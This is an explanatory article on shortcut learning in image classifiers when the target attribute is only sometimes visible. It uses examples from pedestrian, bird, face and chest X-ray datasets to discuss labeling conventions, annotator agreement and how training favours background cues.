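# Shortcut learning in image classifiers when the target attribute is only sometimes visible

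## What it means for an attribute to be only sometimes visible

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label. The label may name the main object in the picture or report a property of it, such as whether a bird has red legs or whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung. The property that the classifier has to report is its **target attribute**. Engineers collect labeled images instead of writing a rule by hand, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs match the labels. The resulting rule may rely on the attribute itself, or on something that usually accompanies the attribute, in which case it works only as long as the two occur together.

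Research on shortcut learning often uses datasets in which every image shows the attribute. In real collections, the attribute can be hidden, as when a pedestrian walks behind a parked car or a bird sits behind leaves, but the label still records its true value. A classifier can match the label on such images only by guessing from the rest of the image.

### The backpack classifier

In a hypothetical example, a town wants software that reports whether a pedestrian carries a backpack. The camera films some people from behind and others from the front. Each label records whether the person carries a backpack, whichever way they face, and most of the people with backpacks in the dataset are walking across a university campus. A view from behind shows whether the person has a backpack, but in a view from the front the body hides it, and the best remaining evidence is the background, such as lawns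 and lecture halls.

The labels in this example are **object-level labels**, which record what is true of the person, object, patient or species, whether or not the image shows it. An **image-level label** would record only what the image shows.

**Standard training** works as follows. For each training image, a loss function compares the network's output with the label and returns a number, close to zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. The procedure then looks for the parameters θ that give the smallest average loss over all *n* training images:

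θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(θ; *xᵢ*, *yᵢ*)

Here *xᵢ* is an image and *yᵢ* is its label. This training objective is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it doesn't specify which pixels the network should use. A network that associates the campus with backpacks lowers its average loss on the front views, where the backpack is hidden, and on most of the rear views.

Engineers usually check the result on images they set aside at random before training. Those images come from the same cameras in the same places, so the campus rule works on them too. The term *shortcut learning* goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which illustrated the problem with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network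 easily classified new images with this layout. When the shapes appeared elsewhere, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned location instead of shape.

Geirhos and colleagues place shortcuts within a taxonomy of decision rules. An overfitting rule works on the training images but fails on new images from the same source. A shortcut works on both and fails only on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended rule still works. Even high accuracy on similar data therefore doesn't show whether a classifier has learned a shortcut or the intended rule. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) still uses almost the same definition of a shortcut.

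### Cues, shortcuts and groups

A **cue** is anything else in the image that correlates with the target attribute, such as the background, another object, or another part of the same object. A **shortcut** is a learned rule that predicts the attribute from a cue and fails when the correlation changes. Cues are properties of the data, so a dataset can contain many of them without a given network relying on any. The literature is less strict about this distinction. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), authors use "spurious" and "shortcut" largely as synonyms.

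Correlations between cue and attribute have two origins, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls world-induced and sampling-induced. Students carry backpacks more often than other people, so that correlation would appear even in a perfectly representative sample of the town. Collecting images on campus during lectures and elsewhere on a Sunday would exaggerate the correlation, and better sampling would remove only the exaggeration.

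Backgrounds are the most familiar cues, but parts of the object itself can also be cues. In bird photographs, for example, beak colour and leg colour often go together. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) show in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* that the features a modern network computes for one body part carry information about the whole bird. Cropping out the background would therefore not stop a leg-colour classifier from using the beak.

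In pedestrian images, the cue is often another attribute. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *A Solution to Co-occurrence Bias*, found that short sleeves and trousers rarely occur together in PA100k, a dataset shot mostly in summer, but do so much more often in PETA, another dataset. Even between two sets of people within PETA, about one in six attribute correlations differed by 0.1 or more. A network that learns such correlations is learning about the season and the particular people photographed.

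A **common case** is an image where the cue and the attribute agree, as they usually do in training: a backpack on campus, or no backpack off campus. A **rare case** is one where they disagree. Images with the same attribute value and the same cue value form a **group**, so the backpack data have four groups. **Worst-group accuracy** is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

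A classifier's accuracy on its worst group can be far below its average accuracy. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. Standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, with blond hair as the attribute and gender as the cue, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

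Both numbers can hold at once because the groups differ greatly in size. Only 56 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images show a waterbird on land. In a test set with the same proportions, a classifier could misclassify every waterbird on land and lose about 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy. The gap also depends on how the network is trained. A comparison in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists worst-group scores of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA for a method that trains with group labels.

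Even a good worst-group score depends on the mix of images within the group. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested Waterbirds with a changed mix of species in the rare group, most existing methods lost a notable part of their worst-group accuracy. The group of backpacks off campus can have the same problem, because moving a camera changes the share of people seen from behind. Where visibility matters, it has to be part of the group definition, which increases the number of groups from four to eight.

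### What counts as visible

An image is **visible** for an attribute if a careful viewer could tell from it whether the attribute is present, and **hidden** otherwise. *VB* (Tripathi, 2026) uses a similar standard to test vision-language models. A claim about a photo is visibly true if a careful human would answer yes with reasonable confidence, and visibly false if they would confidently answer no. When neither answer is justified, the right response is **abstention**, or declining to answer.

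Visibility depends on both the image and the attribute. A frontal photo can show whether a person is wearing glasses without showing whether they are wearing a backpack. The wording of the question also matters. Tripathi's benchmark includes the question of whether a laundry basket is visible in the photo, and if the basket is outside the frame, the answer is a confident no. If the question were whether the room contains a laundry basket, the same photo would call for abstention. Backpack classification is like the question about the room, because the label is whether the person is wearing a backpack, even if the photo can't show it.

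The definition depends on what a human viewer can see, which is a weakness because a network can extract patterns that no human would notice. Dartmouth Health describes an extreme case in which researchers trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Neither habit is visible in a knee X-ray, but the networks reached an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to figures Medical Independent (2025) quotes from the published study. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) The study examined how algorithms pick up confounding variables such as differences in X-ray equipment. A network may therefore predict an attribute better than chance from an image in which it is hidden, so above-chance accuracy is not evidence that the attribute is visible.

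### Four reasons why an attribute is hidden

An attribute can be hidden because another object blocks it, which is common in surveillance images. *A Richly Annotated Dataset for Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) presents 41,585 annotated pedestrian images from a shopping mall. In about a third of them, the person is partly occluded, or covered, by something such as another person, a desk or a large package they are carrying. Simple classifiers trained on unobstructed images had an average accuracy over all attributes that was 5.6% lower on occluded test images than on unobstructed ones. Accuracy fell most for attributes of a single body part, such as shoe type, and hardly changed for body shape.

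*The viewpoint is wrong.* The person's own body, rather than another object, blocks the camera's view, as with a backpack seen from the front. *Real-time pedestrian attribute recognition with YOLOv8 and ResNet18* (2026) lists objects behind the body among the likely sources of error in a current system. Viewpoint is a separate category because it depends on camera placement. If the campus cameras face the entrances and the street cameras point along the pavement, the background will correlate with whether a backpack is visible as well as with whether the person is wearing one.

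*The attribute lies outside the frame.* A bird photo may show only the head, and not the colour of the tail. Li and colleagues count the camera border as a kind of occlusion, which may be good enough for scoring a classifier. But the remedy differs, because a wider crop may recover a part that is outside the frame but not one hidden behind a desk.

*The object is too small or too blurred.* The pedestrian crops in the mall dataset are as small as 36 by 92 pixels, and at that size a bag strap may be a pixel or two wide. Tripathi groups distance with darkness and glare because in each case the object is in the line of sight but the image fails to resolve it. Moving closer or adding light would help.

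Several reasons can apply to the same image, so Tripathi ranks them, with occlusion first, and gives each image a single code. An attribute like beer drinking fits none of the four reasons, because no change of camera would reveal it.

### When seeing nothing is ambiguous

For some attributes, absence is as easy to see as presence. A view of a person from behind shows whether they are wearing a backpack, and a clear view of a bird's legs shows whether they are red.

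It is harder to tell whether someone has a handbag. One glimpse of the bag is enough to confirm it, but the bag can hang on either side, sit in front of the body or be hidden under a coat, so ruling it out requires a view of every place it could be. Small objects make the problem worse. For example, not seeing an earring on a blurred face is weak evidence that the person isn't wearing one.

The same attribute can be of either kind, depending on the viewpoint. From the front, two shoulder straps reveal a backpack, but the lack of visible straps doesn't rule one out, because the person may have slung it over one shoulder or be wearing a scarf over the straps. It is therefore easier to confirm a backpack from the front than to rule one out. Removing the ambiguous front views leaves mostly people with backpacks, which introduces a new correlation between viewpoint and label.

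A yes/no label doesn't distinguish an attribute that is absent from one that is present but not visible, since both tend to be labeled "no". Accuracy does little to reveal this confusion. *Real-time pedestrian attribute recognition with YOLOv8 and ResNet18* notes that overall accuracy in this field is high partly because most attributes are absent from most images. A system can therefore miss many of the bags and still have high accuracy.

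### Avoidable and unavoidable errors

In the usual shortcut problem, every image contains the right evidence, but the network relies on something else. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) say a task has a *perfect stable feature* if some *s*(*x*), computed from the image, determines the label, so that *y* = *d*(*s*(*x*)) for some function *d*. This feature is the bird's body in Waterbirds and the hair in the CelebA task. Given the stable feature, the cue adds no information about the label, and the best possible classifier for the training data is also the best one after the correlation between cue and label changes.

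Standard training can still fail to find that classifier. In a simulation with a stable feature that perfectly predicted the label, Puli and colleagues trained a linear model that classified all its training data correctly but scored below 40% on test data in which the cue indicated the wrong class nine times out of ten.

Hidden images violate the condition. When a person is seen from the front with no straps in view, no *s*(*x*) determines the answer. If a fraction *p* of such people on campus carry backpacks, and nothing else in the picture distinguishes the carriers from the others, any classifier that must answer yes or no will have an error rate on these images of at least the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. A larger network or more images of the same kind would not help, but a second camera would. Using the campus as a cue lowers the error on hidden images as long as the correlation lasts,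 so learning it is statistically justified.

Part of the error is therefore unavoidable and part is learned, and they fall on different images:

| | Common case | Rare case |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible** (rear view) | Backpack and background both lead to the right answer | Only the backpack or bare back leads to the right answer; an error from following the background is learned and avoidable |
| **Hidden** (front view) | The background gives a guess that is usually right | The same guess is wrong; a forced answer can be right here only at the expense of common cases |

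The errors a designer can hope to fix are mostly in the upper right cell, where the network applies a rule that made sense for front views to rear views that did not need it. A worst-group score that pools the two rows combines errors caused by a fault in the network with errors that occur because the camera did not capture the attribute.

Researchers disagree about whether a classifier may acceptably guess from the cue on images where the attribute is hidden. Much work on pedestrians deliberately models the correlations between attributes, on the theory that context supplements weak visual evidence. Zhou and colleagues want to discard these correlations because they shift so much from scene to scene. Their objection is strong for a system that will move to new places, but weaker for a fixed camera with a stable crowd, provided that the user can tell a guess from an observation. A bare yes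 or no does not let the user do this.

### Several separate literatures

No single field studies the whole problem. Work on birds centres on the **concept bottleneck model**, a classifier that first predicts named attributes and then predicts the class from those predictions. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines these models on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. In these photographs, pose, foliage or low resolution often hides an attribute that the species-level label still marks as present. One of the paper's tools is the **occlusion test**, which covers or removes a chosen image region and records how the prediction changes.

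The group measurements come from research on faces and on Waterbirds, and the annotations of viewpoint and blocked body parts come from pedestrian datasets. Sagawa and colleagues divide their images by attribute and cue, while Li and colleagues report accuracy by viewpoint and by occlusion. The eight groups in the backpack example combine both kinds of division.

Doctors treat a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and chest wall, by inserting a tube, so a tube on a chest X-ray is a cue for the disease. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* found that CheXNet, a network for reading chest X-rays, detected pneumothorax poorly in patients without a tube and notably better as the share of patients with one increased. The poor detection matters because patients without a tube have not yet been treated. In another group's training data, according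 to *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray*, about half of the pneumothorax images contained a tube. Neither finding proves that a network relied on the tube, since patients with tubes may differ in other ways.

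## Deciding what the label says when the attribute is hidden

Whoever prepares the backpack dataset has to decide how to label people who face the camera. This decision comes before choosing a network or training method, because the classifier learns from the labels and engineers usually test it against labels of the same kind.

### Three conventions and their errors

Besides image-level and object-level labels, there is a third convention, which adds the value "not visible" to "yes" and "no". If no straps show from the front, the entries are as follows:

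| Image | Image-level, yes/no | Object-level | With "not visible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| From behind, backpack | yes | yes | yes |
| From behind, no backpack | no | no | no |
| From the front, backpack | no | yes | not visible |
| From the front, no backpack | no | no | not visible |

Suppose the dataset has 10,000 images, half from the campus and half from elsewhere, and half of the people in each place face the camera. On campus 80% of people carry a backpack, and elsewhere 20% do. A good network can classify all 5,000 rear views correctly under any of the conventions, so any difference in accuracy comes from the front views.

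Under object-level labels, 2,000 of the 2,500 front views on campus are labeled "yes", as are 500 of the 2,500 front views elsewhere. A network that can't distinguish between the images in a group minimizes the usual loss functions by outputting the share of that group labeled "yes", which is 0.8 for front views on campus and 0.2 for those elsewhere. With a cut-off of one half, it predicts a backpack in every front view on campus and in no front view elsewhere, which produces 500 false alarms and 500 misses.

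Image-level labels are "no" on all 5,000 front views. A face turned to the camera is therefore enough to predict the label, and using the campus would not improve the network's predictions there. The network raises no false alarms on these images, but it misses all 2,500 carriers.

Image-level labels, which mark hidden backpacks absent, produce misses that depend on the viewpoint. Object-level labels mark hidden backpacks present and produce false alarms that depend on the background. If the camera moved to a park that resembles the campus but where only 20% of people carry backpacks, the network with object-level labels would misclassify 80% of the people facing the camera, and the one with image-level labels would misclassify 20%. If 90% of the people in the park carried backpacks, the error rates would be 10% with object-level labels and 90% with image-level labels.

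The image-level convention also creates a shortcut. In the training data, a visible face nearly always goes with the label "no", so the network can use the face as a cue. When someone walking away from the camera glances back, the image shows both a face and a backpack, but the network may still predict "no".

Test scores don't show which convention is better. A classifier that has to answer yes or no can't be expected to score above 90% against object-level labels on these data, because 1,000 of its 10,000 answers will be wrong guesses. It could score 100% against image-level labels, but it would then miss half of all the backpacks in the dataset.

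A "not visible" value also makes 100% accuracy possible, and it lets the user distinguish an observation from a missing one. But the user gets no answer for half the images, and the label file no longer records which of the people facing the camera had a backpack. Images of people glancing over their shoulder are still a problem, because the network may now output "not visible" when a face is in view.

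Object-level labels need a source outside the image, such as a second camera. An annotator who has only the front view and must choose yes or no will probably guess, and the campus is the best clue. If every annotator guesses "yes" for front views on campus, the share of "yes" labels among those images rises from 80% to 100%. The labels then contain the shortcut before training begins, and a test set labeled by the same annotators can't be used to detect it.

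### Bird photographs with one set of labels per species

The bird dataset CUB shows how visibility information can exist but end up unused. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) collected photographs of 200 species from Flickr and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform, to filter and annotate them. The workers' answers to 28 questions per image yield 312 yes/no attributes. The question about belly colour has 15 possible answers.

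*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* records visibility in two places. For each of 15 body parts, five workers per image marked its location and whether it was visible, and Wah and colleagues took the median of the locations. A single worker per image recorded whether each attribute was present and how certain that answer was, on a four-step scale from "not observable" to "definitely". The README in shiyegao's GitHub copy of the dataset lists presence and certainty as separate columns.

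Users of these columns have to allow for mistakes. Saralajew and colleagues show a photograph in which only the bird's head is visible, but the worker marked body and tail attributes as present. *VL-Taboo* (2022), a study of models that link images and text, kept only the attributes that workers had marked as "probably" or "definitely" there. This filter removes labels that workers said they were unsure about, but it keeps guesses they marked with confidence.

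Most work on concept bottleneck models uses a processed version of CUB without the certainty column. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) created it for *Concept Bottleneck Models* by taking a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow image gets the label "black wings", and otherwise none does. They then dropped every attribute present in fewer than 10 species after the vote, which left 112 of the 312. All images of a species have identical labels, so the dataset contains at most 200 different sets of attribute labels.

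Koh and colleagues had good reason to use the vote, because the workers were not bird experts and one might call a belly red where another would call it rufous, a reddish brown. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) adopts the same vote because the original labels are so noisy. It reports that the vote improves overall performance but warns that it can harm fairness in some cases.

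The vote relies on the assumption that all birds of a species share the same attributes. Koh and colleagues call this mostly true of CUB and name three exceptions: occlusion, differences between the sexes, and differences with age. If males of a species have a black throat and females don't, the vote can wrongly label females as having one. With occlusion, the label can be true of the bird even though the photograph doesn't show the attribute, as when a branch hides a bird's red legs. The vote turns image annotations into object-level labels, which are better suited to describing birds than to testing what a network can see.

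Hidden attributes can also distort the vote. Most species have about 60 photographs. Suppose all birds of one species have red legs, but the legs are visible in only 25 of its 60 photographs. If the hidden cases count as "absent", the vote is 25 to 35 and the whole species is labelled as not having red legs. If they are left out, the vote is 25 to 0 and the label is correct. Anyone who repeats the procedure on another dataset needs to decide how to treat hidden cases before counting.

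Saralajew and colleagues found that the species labels agree with the original image annotations on about 82% of image–attribute pairs. The vote removes an attribute more often than it adds one. In 64–65% of the disagreements, the worker marked the attribute present and the species label marks it absent. In the rest, about 6% of all pairs, the species label marks the attribute present and the worker marked it absent, typically because a feature of the species is out of view. These contradictions are a larger problem than they look because they all fall among the "present" labels, which are a minority (Koh and colleagues give the average ratio of present to absent as about 1 to 9).

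Koh and colleagues ignored the visibility data during training but used them in a later experiment. Their models let a person correct a predicted attribute and see how the predicted species changes. To simulate such corrections, they replaced the predicted attributes with the species-level labels, but set any attribute that was not visible to 0, whatever its label. Since 0 also means "absent", the same hidden red legs could count as present during training and as absent during a correction. The rule prevents simulated corrections from marking hidden attributes as present, but a yes/no attribute has no third value for "not visible".

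The bottleneck models in that paper predicted individual attributes with an error of only about 3% on test images. But the test labels were also species-level, so a network that recognised the species could get every attribute right without detecting any of them in the image. The low error therefore doesn't show whether the network used the legs.

Koh and colleagues also worked with knee X-rays, where some findings were missing because no one had recorded them, not because anything blocked the view. Radiologists graded every knee for osteoarthritis on a scale from 0 to 4, but they assessed most of the more specific findings, such as bone spurs, only in participants who had reached grade 2 or higher in at least one knee at some point. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and set these findings to zero, on the assumption that people without osteoarthritis didn't have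 them. This made a knee that no one had assessed for these findings look the same in the data as a healthy one. The findings could no longer separate most knees of grade 0 from those of grade 1, so Koh and colleagues had to merge the two grades.

### Facial hair and the rules between attributes

Face datasets usually have no way to mark an attribute as hidden. CelebA, which has about 200,000 images and 40 yes/no attributes, labels every person as bald or not bald, even someone in a hat. *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2023) introduces FH37K, a dataset that does mark hidden attributes. It contains 37,565 face images, most of them from CelebA and the rest from a larger web collection. Its 22 attributes fall into five groups: beard area, beard length, mustache, sideburns and baldness. Each group includes the value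 "Info Not Vis", for information not visible.

The annotation guide clarifies cases that the attribute names leave ambiguous. For example, the "chin area" lies between two vertical lines through the outer corners of the eyes, and a beard of uneven length is labeled by its longest part. If a beard is only partly visible, the annotator marks both the value for the visible part and "Info Not Vis". This double entry conflicts with the paper's requirement that a model give exactly one positive answer in each group. Recording the value and its visibility in separate fields would remove the conflict.

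*Logical Consistency* defines three kinds of rule between attributes. Some attributes exclude each other, such as "clean shaven" and "chin area". Some depend on another attribute and can't be true unless it is. Some groups cover every possibility, so one value in the group has to be true. A prediction is impossible if it breaks an exclusion or a dependency, and incomplete if no value in a group reaches the cut-off.

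Wu, Bezold and colleagues trained classifiers in several ways and scored each one twice, first attribute by attribute as usual and then with every logically inconsistent prediction counted as wrong. They also tested a simple repair, which picks the highest-scoring value whenever a group has no positive answer. These are their average accuracies in percent on FH37K, for networks pretrained on a general image collection:

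| Training method | Usual scoring | Consistency required | Consistency required, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 90.22 | 53.29 | 88.83 |
| Loss reweighted for rare attributes | 88.96 | 46.46 | 49.39 |
| Loss with a penalty for broken rules | 90.63 | 42.86 | 89.46 |

The last column shows that most of the drop from 90% to 53% comes from the cut-off rather than from what the network has learned. On 603,910 other face images, the standard network made 240,761 incomplete predictions and only 6,001 impossible ones. In the incomplete predictions, no value reached the cut-off, although one of the values was usually right. The reweighted network made 313,044 impossible predictions, and filling gaps barely helped it. The method with the penalty reached 89.89% when the repair was also applied during training.

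An incomplete prediction is also not a sign that the beard is hidden, because the network could have predicted "Info Not Vis" and did not.

In *LogicNet*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023) extended the dataset to FH41K by adding 3,712 images, mainly to cover rare attributes. The number of people who are bald only on the sides, for example, rose from 161 to 1,316. They also trained a second network to recognise inconsistent sets of labels, partly on correct labels that they had deliberately corrupted, and used its output to train the classifier. To keep the many absent attributes from dominating the score, they averaged the accuracy on present labels and the accuracy on absent labels. Requiring consistency lowered the standard method's score on this measure from 79.23% to 48.50% on FH37K and from 83.88% to 56.71% on FH41K. LogicNet's score fell less, from 83.65% to 71.55% on FH37K and from 85.66%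 to 74.50% on FH41K.

LogicNet's advantage is smaller when other methods are also allowed to fill in missing answers. With this repair, the standard method reached 80.14% on FH37K, higher than LogicNet with or without it. On FH41K, LogicNet with the repair scored 81.53%, against 79.12% for the standard method. LogicNet offers fairly consistent output without a correction step afterwards.

*LogicNet* gives the example that a hat hides the information needed to judge baldness, as sunglasses do for narrow or closed eyes. This differs from the rule against a goatee without a beard, a combination that is impossible under CelebA's definitions. Bald people often wear hats, so "hat" and "bald" conflict only as descriptions of what is visible in one image. If a dataset has only yes and no labels, a rule forbidding the pair would label every bald person in a hat as not bald. If the baldness group includes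 "Info Not Vis", the rule can assign that value instead. The designer therefore has to know whether the labels describe the image or the person before writing rules between attributes.

Consistent labels can still be wrong, and CelebA's are often both inconsistent and wrong. Wu, Tian and colleagues found 1,503 images labeled both "bald" and "receding hairline", and 235 labeled both "mustache" and "no beard". When Wu, Bezold and colleagues reviewed CelebA images whose labels implied a beard, a large fraction had no facial hair, and 253 didn't contain a face.

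### Chest X-rays with labels from the whole report

In chest radiography, an image's label often comes from a report about several images. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, review four large collections: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest. A radiologist examines all the images from one visit, which together are called a study, and writes a report. Software then searches the report for mentions of diseases, and most of these systems give every image in the study the same label.

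MIMIC-CXR contains 377,110 images from 227,835 studies, or about 1.7 images per study. A typical study pairs a frontal image with one from the side. If a small pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) is visible only from the side, the frontal image still gets the label "effusion". This is an object-level label, with the patient as the object, and training on it rewards a network for finding something else in the frontal image that correlates with effusions.

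The radiologist may also know things that none of the images show, and a diagnosis can rest partly on that knowledge. For example, one MIMIC-CXR report that Rafferty and Rajan reproduce mentions the patient's history of Hodgkin's lymphoma and a comparison with earlier radiographs. Rafferty and Rajan kept only the frontal images for their experiments. This removes differences between views, but the remaining labels may depend on a side view that is no longer in the dataset.

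The software also made a simpler error on the same report. It labeled the study as pneumonia, although the radiologist had concluded that there was no sign of pneumonia. Better text processing can correct such mistakes with negation, which have nothing to do with visibility, but it can't recover which of two images showed the effusion if the radiologist didn't write it down.

Radiologists also express doubt in their reports, as when they "cannot exclude" an effusion. CheXpert keeps "uncertain" as a separate label, while ChestX-ray14 often reduces it to yes or no. Rafferty and Rajan find no consensus on how best to handle uncertain findings but prefer to keep the uncertainty. Even with CheXpert, researchers can discard it. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) gets a yes/no task by converting both "uncertain" and "negative" to 0, which marks every uncertain finding as absent.

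An "uncertain" label records a radiologist's doubt about the patient after seeing the whole study, so it can't substitute for "not visible". A radiologist can be certain of a finding that is hidden in one image, or doubt a finding even when the image shows the relevant region clearly.

### A labeling procedure

The first step is to write a visibility rule for each attribute, with example images and a decision for each borderline case. The rule for backpacks has to treat presence and absence separately, because straps seen from the front confirm a backpack, but a front view without visible straps doesn't rule one out. Such a rule makes the label correlate with viewpoint, so annotators should also record the viewpoint to let an analyst find that correlation later.

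Two annotators then label the same sample independently, judging visibility before the attribute. A random sample works if images with a hidden attribute are common, but if they are rare, it is better to draw extra images from the cameras that produce them. Wu, Bezold and colleagues had a new annotator relabel 1,000 random images with the same guide and no access to the earlier labels, and put the consistency at 94.05%. That is a useful check on the guide, but readers can't tell from a single figure whether the disagreements were about beards in plain view or partly hidden ones. Agreement is also easy because most of the 22 attributes are absent from any one face.

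Suppose two annotators check 1,000 backpack images. Both call 550 visible and 350 hidden, and they disagree about the other 100, with each of them calling 50 of those visible. They agree on visibility 90% of the time, but some of that would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the two annotators answered independently at their own overall rates. Each marks the attribute as visible in 60% of the images, so *p*ₑ = 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 and κ = 0.38/0.48, or about 0.79. A low value would mean the rule is too vague, and the annotators should revise it before they label the rest of the images.

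Agreement on the backpack itself needs separate figures for visible and hidden images. For this sample only, the annotators can also enter their best guess where they see nothing. Suppose they agree on 539 of the 550 visible images (98%) and 315 of the 350 hidden ones (90%). The combined figure of about 95% is poor evidence of good labeling, because more than a third of the agreements concern backpacks that neither annotator could see. High agreement on hidden images is a warning sign, because it probably means that both annotators guessed from the campus. Low agreement on visible images suggests an unclear definition or careless work.

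Disagreements about images where the attribute is visible need to be resolved. For the overall osteoarthritis grade in the knee dataset, two experts read each X-ray and a third settled the important differences. If the third reading matched neither of the others, the three met to agree on a grade. A small project can reserve this process for the sample and for images in rare groups, where a few wrong labels change the score most.

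The finished file should record visibility in its own field, next to the attribute value. The value field holds the best available truth about the person, or stays empty if nobody knows it, and another field gives the source, such as the image itself, a second camera or a medical report. An engineer can derive all three conventions from these fields. Object-level labels use the value alone. Image-level labels are "yes" only where the backpack is present and visible. The third convention replaces the value with "not visible" wherever visibility is "no". The engineer can also leave hidden images out of the loss for that attribute. If the file has only a single yes/no column, nobody can tell which "no" entries mean that the annotator saw a bare back and which mean that the back was hidden.

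## How training leads a classifier to rely on other cues

Suppose a second camera lets the town give every person a correct object-level label. Standard training on these labels can still produce a classifier that relies mainly on the background. One reason is that when the backpack is often out of view, the background predicts more of the labels than the backpack does. The other is that networks learn some features much sooner than others under gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts their parameters in many small steps.

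### Three rules for the same 10,000 images

Take a new set of 10,000 images in which half the people carry a backpack. A share *v* = 0.4 of the images is visible for the attribute. In a share *p* = 0.9 the background agrees with the label. Visibility doesn't depend on the label or on the background, so the images divide as follows:

| | Common case | Rare case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible** | 3,600 | 400 | 4,000 |
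| **Hidden** | 5,400 | 600 | 6,000 |

A classifier could use the backpack where it is visible and guess at random elsewhere. This attribute rule is right on all visible images and half of the hidden ones, so its accuracy is *v* + (1 − *v*)/2 = (1 + *v*)/2, or 70%. A cue rule that uses only the background, and predicts "yes" on campus and "no" elsewhere, has an accuracy of *p*, or 90%. A combined rule uses the backpack where it is visible and the background otherwise, which gives an accuracy of *v* + (1 − *v*)*p*, or 94%.

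The cue rule is more accurate than the attribute rule when *p* > (1 + *v*)/2, or equivalently when *v* < 2*p* − 1. If *p* = 0.9, the backpack would have to be visible in more than 80% of the images for the attribute rule, which looks only at the backpack, to be more accurate than the cue rule, which ignores the person.

Training doesn't minimise the error rate directly, though. The usual objective is the log loss, which is −ln *q* for an image whose correct label receives probability *q*. Let each rule state honest probabilities: certainty where it sees the backpack or bare back, 0.5 where it tosses a coin and 0.9 where it follows the background. With H(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), the averages in nats (the unit for natural logarithms) are:

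| Rule | Accuracy | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute, otherwise a coin toss | 70% | (1 − *v*) ln 2 ≈ 0.416 |
| Cue alone | 90% | H(*p*) ≈ 0.325 |
| Attribute where visible, otherwise the cue | 94% | (1 − *v*) H(*p*) ≈ 0.195 |

The ranking is the same under log loss, but the threshold is lower. The cue rule has the smaller loss only when *v* < 1 − H(*p*)/ln 2, which is about 0.53. If the backpack were visible in 60% of the images, the cue rule would still be more accurate, but the attribute rule would have the lower loss. This is because the cue rule assigns 90% probability to the wrong class when it makes a mistake, while the attribute rule never assigns a wrong class more than 50%.

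The combined rule does best on both measures, but only by a small margin. The cue rule is 40 percentage points more accurate than a coin toss on every image. Adding the backpack to the rule gains another 4 points, which come from the 400 rare cases where the backpack is visible.

### A sound guess and a learning failure

The cue rule makes 1,000 errors. Of these, 600 are on images where the attribute is hidden. They are unavoidable in the sense of the first section, because following the background is the best response to the training distribution for those images, and the combined rule makes the same errors. The other 400 are on images where the attribute is visible. They are a learning failure, because the combined rule makes no errors on those images.

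The two kinds of error also respond differently when the classifier is used in a new place. Where the background agrees with the label half the time, the combined rule's accuracy falls to 70% and the cue rule's to 50%. Where it agrees only 10% of the time, the combined rule scores 46% and the cue rule 10%, while the attribute rule stays at 70%. Fixing the learning failure would therefore prevent background changes from causing errors on images where the attribute is visible, but not on those where it is hidden.

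### How the cue gets ahead

The simplest classifier that could learn the combined rule has two inputs. Let *a* be +1 for a visible backpack, −1 for a visible bare back and 0 if the attribute is hidden, and let *c* be +1 on campus and −1 elsewhere. The classifier computes the score *w*ₐ*a* + *w*꜀*c* and converts it to a probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Both weights start at zero. Under log loss, each image contributes to the weight updates in proportion to the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label.

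At the start, that probability is 0.5 for every image. The 4,000 visible images all push the attribute weight up, for a total push of 4,000 × 0.5 = 2,000. The 9,000 common cases push the cue weight up and the 1,000 rare ones push it down, for a net push of 8,000 × 0.5 = 4,000. The cue weight therefore grows twice as fast at first. In general, the ratio of the cue weight's initial growth to the attribute weight's is (2*p* − 1)/*v*, so the cue weight grows faster at first exactly when *v* < 2*p* − 1, the same threshold as for accuracy.

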